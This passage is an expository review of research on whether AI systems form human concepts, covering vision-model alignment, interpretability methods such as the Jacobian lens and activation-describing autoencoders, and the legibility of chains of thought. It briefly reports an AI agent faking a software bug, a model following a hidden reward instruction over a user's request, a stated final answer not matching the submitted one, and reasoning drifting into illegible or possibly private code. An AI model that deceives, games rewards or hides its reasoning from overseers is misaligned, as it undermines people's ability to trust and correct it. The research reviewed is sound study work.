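In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new human judgements on trios of pictures at three levels of abstraction to see where the models had differed from people. Some trios came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and the rest had two pictures from one category and one from outside it.

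| Kind of trio | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(The retrained models can beat the human figure because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, which any one person often disagrees with.)

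Before retraining, the models were best at picking out the picture that fell outside a category, and some matched people about as well as people match each other. They were worst at the broadest comparisons, where the weakest model did barely better than guessing. Such a model may recognise lizards well and still place them closer to some plants than to other animals.

Retraining also made the models better at classifying new pictures from one labelled example per category, improving their accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. But people chose the categories in those tests, which gives an advantage to a model that groups things as people do. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily show that human groupings reflect real structure in the world.

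### Typical birds and compact categories

People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of gradation in more than 40 language models, using human ratings from the 1970s that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The researchers first sorted the models' vectors for the items into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Larger models did not reliably match the human categories better. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. The researchers then tested whether the vectors for typical members were closest to the vector for the category's name, as "robin" should be to "bird". Most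 models' correlation with people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a tradeoff between compression and nuance. They score any way of grouping items with

L = complexity + spread

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Eight kitchen items in one group have a complexity of 0 bits, two groups of four have 1 bit, and eight separate groups have 3. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compact categories, while people keep less efficient ones that support flexible reasoning.

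This conclusion seems too strong. The clustering method, k-means, minimises the spread, which is calculated from distances between the models' own vectors, so human categories were bound to do worse on that measure than the groups k-means produced. The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but most of those correlations come from a model's input vectors, before any layer has processed the word. At the layers that sorted the categories best, the correlations were weaker still. Xu and colleagues took their vectors from a model that had read a description and examples, and the similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs. The two results don't conflict, because similarity and typicality are different things, but they suggest that the answer depends a good deal on where in the model researchers look.

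### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks can also sort pictures by features that mean nothing to people. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered the pixels of ordinary photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until a trained network misclassified each one. The network might classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, for example. They then labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the labels in this training set would look random.

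The new network still classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, whereas guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help identify them. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them.

In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. Non-robust features were largely useless to those networks, while robust ones remained useful. The team concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. If so, these features are weaker evidence than they seem that the world contains useful abstractions that people lack. They are also poor candidates for concepts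 that any capable system would find, though a network trained on labels may still depend on them.

### Where the agreement stops

Networks and people agree best on everyday categories, such as which things are dogs. They agree less on which members of a category are typical, which members resemble each other most, and how categories relate to one another. Before retraining, vision models' judgements often differed most from people's on the broadest comparisons, so "broad agreement with different details" is only partly right for these models.

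*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults from the United States, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. In three tasks, participants chose the picture that matched a sample, based on what the pictures showed in one task, the regularity of shapes in another, and relations between things in the third. The more abstract the task, the more the choices of both networks and monkeys differed from those of adults. The networks' choices differed even though their internal similarities shared some structure with those of every human group.

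## What has been found inside models trained on human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they should have human concepts if any AI does. In 2026, researchers published several new ways to read a model's activations and used them to find internal states that correspond to ordinary words and affect how the model reasons. However, nearly all of these methods give their results in human words, so they are poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack.

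### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the internal states that a model could put into words. They mostly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a transformer like this one, a fixed table of numbers converts the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Vectors in the middle layers are harder to read because the later layers have not yet processed them.

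The Jacobian lens estimates what the later layers usually do. Suppose you change the vector h at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The change spreads through the rest of the network and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a final vector moves for a small change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

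J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

To read a state, they multiply it by the average table and then apply the model's own last step:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks the tokens that this state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

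The averaging matters because one state can have different effects in different prompts. A state for "spider" might raise the chance of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a story. Over many prompts, these effects should mostly average out, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

The lens gives each token its own direction in the activations, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states you can build by adding together a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They can split any state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and just predicts the next token in the last few, so the interesting readings come from the layers in between.

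### Swapping soccer for rugby

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they removed the part of the activations along the soccer vector and added an equal amount along the rugby vector, the model answered "Rugby".

They also told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it could detect. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read the question, the model reported lightning. It named the planted concept in most trials. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector does more than make the model say "lightning" immediately.

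In other experiments, researchers changed an intermediate step that the model never wrote down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced that vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps gave the predicted answer in 70% of trials. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A person would write down the same steps, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for a single addition looked nothing like the one taught in school.

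Swapping the "spider" vector could change the answer directly if that vector contains a little of "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves. Those swaps took effect later in the network than swaps of the middle step, by about 17% at the median, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the 2023 Othello study. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, and considered a more general version of the objection. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a vague "Frenchness" with "is a capital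 city" without ever identifying France as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the evidence is less clear for that model.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different operations use the same vector. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This is close to the strict definition of an internal symbol, which enters the same operations whatever its content. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. In most failures, the original concept's lens vector was already weak before the swap, so the model may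 have been representing those concepts in another way.

### A small part with a large effect

To test whether the J-space has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations after a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

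They repeated the "think of a sport" experiment, for many categories, with each part in turn. A swap counted as a success if the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers. In a second experiment, on 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, the new answer had to come first:

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item | Using an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
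| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The contrast between 59% and 5% shows that J-space directions have far more effect for their size than the remainder, but not that they would outweigh it at their natural strength. The researchers scaled all the changes in the first experiment to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, which gives it only about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so they had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder.

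The last row is stronger evidence. When the researchers kept the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the remainder lost almost all of its influence on the answer, so it seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

### What the model does without words

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

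A similar test used the length of a line of text. A model that continues a passage with fixed line breaks must track how many characters it has used. While it did this, the lens showed no number words, and swapping the forties for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases, so a blank reading doesn't mean that the model lacks a concept.

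The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to near zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions and judging a text's sentiment.

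These results resemble the "global workspace" theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain has a small shared store that many specialised processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list many differences from the brain. They were also struck that J-space activations are "spiky", with a few very strong values, as they would expect from a continuous system imitating discrete symbols.

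A list of active words falls far short of a system of symbols. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem about unstructured sets of features. The model must somehow keep track of the role each word plays, perhaps with mechanisms like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B, but the lens doesn't show these mechanisms.

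### A shared word and a shared concept

The swaps are good evidence that a symbol plays the same role in inference as the human concept, which is one part of a match. People infer eight legs from "spider" and six from "ant", and the model's answers followed the same pattern after a swap. At least some of its reasoning therefore uses internal states tied to human words.

The experiments provide much less evidence about which cases a state covers. A lens vector for "cup" could produce all the right answers about coffee and saucers and still respond to soup bowls with handles. To find out, researchers would have to show a model Labov's odd-looking vessels, or descriptions of them, and see when "cup" appears. Most of the swaps also involved typical facts, such as capital cities, which don't test how a concept extends to strange new cases.

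Even a clear reading can be a poor guide to what the model represents. After a list that began with "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the lens showed many animal names, including some not yet on the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. So "zebra" in a reading might mean that the model is representing zebras or animals in general.

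Nanda and two students found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the lens showed Chinese characters for "what does this mean". These characters seemed to play a causal part in how the model interpreted the sentence, though the result is preliminary. If it holds up, a phrase that people use to ask a question also has a function in the model's internal processing.

A more basic limit is that the lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so every reading is a list of tokens, whatever the state represents. A concept whose name takes several tokens appears in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection". Nanda adds that many models split numbers into single digits, so they have no token for twenty-two, though they probably have a direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to build vectors for longer phrases, but a concept that people have no phrase for would still be missing.

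Some readings make no sense to anyone, and these might be noise or the nearest available words for something that has no name. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so many other concepts could lie outside it. When Gurnee and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, those outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. This makes it less likely that the model has many hidden concepts that humans lack, though people or language models had to describe those features in words too.

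### Why words might shape the reasoning

Nanda suggests why the state a model uses to reason silently about a concept might be related to the word for that concept. On this account, the many parts of the network that use a concept need to share one direction for it. Any direction would work, but for basketball, training favours the one that makes the model say "basketball". Some prompts always call for that word, so training repeatedly pushes towards that direction, while pushes in other directions tend to cancel out.

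This explanation applies to systems that learn to produce human language. Gurnee and colleagues tested one of its consequences by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through a task, asking it to reflect on its principles, and training it only on the reflections. They tested the trained model without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words like "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22.

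So training a model in what it would say can change how it acts even when it doesn't say it. Kambhampati and colleagues had wondered whether a machine that explains itself in human terms would come to reason in them, and this is some evidence that it can. Nanda liked the experiment but thought several theories could have predicted the result, so it does little to support the J-space account in particular.

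### Turning activations into sentences

A list of tokens can't express much, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in full sentences. Their method uses two networks, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error:

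error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. To judge the result, they compare this error with that of always guessing the average vector, h̄:

score = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variance was lost on the way through language. The lost part could be noise, fine detail, or distinctions that are hard to put into words, and the score doesn't distinguish among these.

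The training goal doesn't require readable English, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary summaries of the text. The networks use human language because of this initial training, which alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The researchers later checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning.

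The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred at several positions in the text was more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but that doesn't work for a claim that the model suspects a trick or is planning a rhyme.

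Interventions provide a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Researchers took a description of its state at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the old and new descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new endings were strange. In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers much more often, which is stronger evidence than the rhyme result because the edit did not contain the answer.

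Even an accurate reconstruction would not prove a match. Suppose somebody trained such a pair of networks on the dishwasher robot in its original kitchen, where every cup had a handle and no bowl did. The verbalizer could write "this is a cup" whenever the handle symbol K was active, and the reconstructor could rebuild K perfectly from that sentence. A fluent but wrong description would therefore score 1.

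### What single neurons do

A third line of research looks at single neurons, the hidden units in a network's layers. For years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. In InceptionV1, an early vision model, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those concepts.

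*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks looked messy because of design flaws and weak tools.

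Cammarata also argues that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, as inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), sorted each neuron's activity by the computation it took part in and tested whether short written descriptions could predict when the neuron would fire. It also reports that most of the activity is dispensable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through only some of its components, and keeping just the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in those components raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

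That figure comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 others, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so anyone tracing how it processes one token would have far more neurons to interpret. These counts also don't show whether the neurons represent human concepts.

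Most earlier studies looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came closer to the question of meaning by studying what a neuron does when it fires. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

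Whether a neuron represents one concept can depend on whether we judge it by its output or by human categories. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" as the next word when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron has one effect on the output, but no human concept covers both an evangelist and a piece of software that share only a name. Grouping them by the next word makes sense for a system that predicts text, but would be odd for a person.

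In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. The gap with the classifiers may come partly from how Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons, but we would also expect a gap if the neurons' categories only roughly matched the human labels.

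This work has made single neurons look far more orderly than they did a few years ago. It is less certain that this order matches human concepts, because a neuron counts as "interpretable" when a person or a language model can describe it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers first wanted to look inside models partly to anticipate surprising behavior in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on familiar text may not help much in those situations.

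### Coining new words

The lens, the verbalizer and the descriptions of neurons are all biased toward finding human concepts, because they describe a state with the human words that fit it best, and some words will always fit best. A fit is therefore weak evidence that the model and its users have the same concept, unless researchers also look for cases where the words fail.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's 2025 position paper centers on this worry. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, so they treat understanding AI as a communication problem. If we describe a machine's concept with an existing word, we bring along everything the word means to us, and we tend to see what we expected. They propose coining new words instead, some to teach machines precise human ideas and others to give people names for machine concepts. A good new word, like "doomscrolling", should be general enough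 to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

Researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary to give users a way to ask for particular kinds of answers. They froze the model and trained only the vector for each new word, using examples of the responses that word should produce. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. Since nothing else in the model changed, it must already have been able to produce such answers.

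These experiments support the method of coining new words better than the premise that machines hold concepts people lack. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so the new words conveyed human concepts to the machine. To show that the premise is true, researchers would have to teach people a word for a machine concept that people had never distinguished.

In a follow-up, the same group trained new words in the same way, then asked the model to explain in ordinary language what each one meant. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to a person. For instance, asking for a "lack" answer made the model's answers much shorter. The group calls such words machine-only synonyms.

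No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief", though the meanings are distantly connected. The model evidently associates something with the word that people don't, so a researcher who saw "lack" in a Jacobian lens reading could easily misinterpret it. But the mismatch is more in the word than in the idea, since people understand what a short answer is. This example is much better evidence that a shared vocabulary can hide differences in use than that models have concepts people can't understand.

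## Whether the words in a model's written reasoning carry their usual meaning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. The model reads this text back as it writes, so the words can serve as symbols in its reasoning, and people can read them directly, unlike the model's internal symbols. But developers usually improve these models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which does not require words such as "therefore" to keep their usual meaning. Researchers can therefore use chains of thought to test directly whether a system that starts with human words keeps using them as people do when it is rewarded only for results.

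Writing before answering clearly helps a model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes a model's reasoning tokens from its reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. The tokens carry the state of the computation from one step to the next, and this could help the model even if it doesn't use the words with their English meaning. Similarly, a waiter could write "moon" on a pad whenever table six wants the bill, which would remind him to bring it but mislead anyone else who read the pad.

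Kambhampati's group proposed a common language between people and machines in 2021, but it thinks people are too quick to treat chains of thought as such a language. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticises researchers who look for human patterns of thought in this text. The best-known example is the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote partway through a problem, which its developers took as a sign of sudden realisation. Such a reading is nearly impossible to check, because R1 writes pages of ambiguous English and outsiders can't see its training data.

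### Mazes with checkable reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small networks on reasoning with an exact meaning. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning came from A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first. It scores each square n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A square four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* records "create" when it adds a square to its list and "close" when it has dealt with one. The resulting record is called a trace, and a program can check every line of it.

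The networks had about 380 million parameters and knew no English. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of one type, either corridors without loops or grids with randomly placed walls. Some networks learned from correct traces. For others, the researchers swapped the traces around, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the trace of a different maze. They then tested each network on 1,000 new mazes of its own type:

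| Type of maze | Traces in training | Mazes solved | Solutions with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 2.3% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 100% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 18.9% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 100% |

A network trained without traces on corridor mazes solved only 10%. So traces helped a lot, but they helped at least as much when they had nothing to do with the maze. They did have to be consistent. In a smaller experiment that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell when a few traces were swapped and recovered as the share of swapped traces grew.

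These results show that a trace can be useful without having its usual meaning, but they don't show that traces never have it. The network that learned from correct corridor traces produced a fully valid trace for nearly 98% of the mazes it solved, even though a single wrong line among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. Validity fell on harder problems. Another network, trained on corridor mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens, solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and nearly half of those solutions came with an invalid trace.

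Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the main networks further training that rewarded correct paths. The network trained on correct random-wall traces went from solving 56.2% of its mazes to solving 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with an invalid trace rose from 18.9% to 56.6%. The corridor network also improved, but its traces stayed about 98% valid, so rewarding correct paths doesn't always make traces lose their meaning.

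Maze networks are very different from models trained on much of the internet. The group got largely similar results when it fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, but it could not control what that model had learned beforehand.

### Dots and numbers

An older result suggests that even meaningless text can help a transformer, because each extra token gives it more room to compute. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The networks did better when they could produce a row of dots before answering, but they needed specially designed training to benefit from the dots.

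With arithmetic, the content of the text seems to matter more. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Replacing each written number with one special token that stood for the whole number worked even better than the original text for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another kind of problem with larger numbers. So the model seems to need the intermediate results, but not the sentences around them or even the usual digits.

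Readable text can still mislead. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the wording of a chain of thought gives a reasonable idea of which steps influenced a wrong answer, but hardly any idea of which ones influenced a right answer. An odd example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the reports the company publishes with its models. During training, the model had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times and even wrote "Final answer: 0.85", then submitted 0.82. Anyone can read those words, but they did not do the job that "final answer" normally does. (Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition had a similar fault, but it gave that account after the sum.)

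### Unreadable reasoning in R1

In 2025 Arun Jose reported that several reasoning models wrote passages that were hard or impossible to read. Jose had another model, GPT-4o, score each chain of thought, with higher scores for less readable text. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30 on 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, and Alibaba's QwQ averaged 3.78.

R1 is an openly available model, so many companies run copies of it, and all of Jose's requests had gone to one host, Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another host, Novita:

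| | Targon's copy | Novita's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the reasoning from Targon's copy of R1 was least readable, that copy was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. This suggests that the gibberish came from a badly configured copy rather than from how R1 reasons. Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper had not supported some of its claims.

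Jose also replied, reasonably, that an illegible passage might be worse than a clear one but still better than nothing. When Jose had the model answer each of 100 questions 100 times, the legibility of its reasoning had little correlation with accuracy overall. On many individual questions, though, accuracy was noticeably higher or lower when the reasoning was more legible.

The scoring method is also a problem. Jose heard from others that GPT-4o gave high scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limits to using a model as the judge, and difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

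### The card puzzle

A faulty host isn't a concern when a company studies its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In a few long tasks, the reasoning became illegible, filling up with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. In the most extreme case, a card puzzle, the model would start in ordinary language, but in most of the long attempts its text gradually became incomprehensible. It usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

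Parts of the excerpt that Anthropic published follow a pattern, although its rows of skulls and the German word "verdammt" ("damn") make it look like nonsense at first. At one point the model lists {6♠}+2, then {6♠ 9♥}+1, then {6♠ 9♥ 4♣} with the word "FULL". These entries make sense if the puzzle has three spare places for cards, the brackets show which cards occupy them, and the number after the plus sign shows how many are free. The skulls tend to appear when the model runs out of room. A person who had spent an hour on the same puzzle might write something similar, but the whole plan would be much harder to follow than these three entries.

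The finished model was usually easier to follow, though its reasoning was denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. In rare cases it was almost completely illegible. In one test the model put the Chinese word for "prove" in an English sentence about a backup file. The word made sense there, so the model had changed languages without changing the meaning.

The trend has not continued in later models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and did not find this drift into dense notation. The closest cases were single foreign words in otherwise coherent text. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated that model's reasoning slightly less legible than Opus 5's but more legible than Mythos 5's. Opus 5 performs about as well as Fable 5 on many tests, so a capable model evidently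 doesn't have to write this way. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic had to train Opus 5 to write legibly.

### Four explanations

Models may produce strange reasoning text because they are inventing an efficient private code. Some developers penalise long chains of thought, which favours fitting more into fewer tokens. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, provide some indirect support. They gave weaker models unfinished chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how much these helped the weaker models finish the task. Chains from the most accurate models and from the most efficient ones helped least. A private code would explain this, but so would strong models skipping steps that weaker ones need.

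DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalise length, shortened animal names in its reasoning about logic puzzles, writing "Dg" for "Dog". But "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens and would have taken 89 with the words written out in full, which counts against the idea that the abbreviations are a code that evolved to save tokens.

Strange text might instead be a useless leftover of training. When a model rambles and then gets the right answer, the reward reinforces the rambling too. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", where the second "disclaim" has no obvious use. But a researcher who compared o3's reasoning at different stages of training reported that most of this repetition appeared during later safety training, which also acted directly on the reasoning text. The reward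 for correct answers may therefore not be the cause of the repetition.

A third possibility is that words drift from their usual meanings, since nothing corrects a shift in a word's use if the answers stay right. The best-controlled example is the random-wall maze network, whose traces lost their meaning while its answers improved. The agents that Lee, Cho and Kiela rewarded only for success also drifted from ordinary language. Even before its safety training, o3 used some words in unusual ways, and "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Most other companies' models stay much closer to normal English. This might mean that drift is rare, or that developers correct it, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned R1 on readable reasoning between rounds of reward training.

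Finally, the text might be ordinary shorthand that readers fail to follow. The card notation fits this explanation well, and so do some mistakes in Chinese. People often type Chinese by spelling out a word's sound, which makes it easy to pick a wrong character with the same pronunciation. Models sometimes make this error in their reasoning, although they don't type. They presumably copied it from people's hasty notes, which also contain dropped words and abbreviations.

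Different explanations can apply to different passages, or to the same one, since a word might drift at first and later become useful. Shorthand seems to best explain much of Claude's card notation, and leftovers seem to best explain o3's repetition. The evidence for an efficient private code is the weakest.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most informative experiment would be to alter a strange passage, let the model continue from there, and see how often it still reached the right answer. The explanations predict different results, as does the possibility that the passage only gives the model room to compute:

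| What the passage is | Delete it | Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | Rewrite it in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls unless someone has cracked the code |
| Useless leftover | No change | No change | No change |
| Words with drifted meanings | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change if the rewriter knows the new meanings |
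| Ordinary shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change |
| Room to compute | Accuracy falls | No change | No change if the length stays the same |

A private code and drifted words would look much alike in this experiment, because both require the rewriter to learn a new vocabulary. Comparing copies of the model saved during training could help distinguish them. Later copies should need fewer tokens to solve the same problems if the model is developing a code, but not if its words are only drifting. Repeating the training would also help, since chance drift should change the meanings of different words each time.

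Length can easily confound such tests. In one informal experiment with QwQ, a researcher gave the model complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. Chains that a judge rated less legible led to more correct answers, which made the strange text seem useful, but the effect disappeared when the researcher controlled for length.

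## What systems learn without human examples

When a language model has a human concept, it is hard to know whether the concept came from human text or from the world the text describes. Systems that learn without human text or games to copy help separate these two sources. If such a system develops the concepts people use, those concepts must have come from its task, from the world, or from something its engineers built in.

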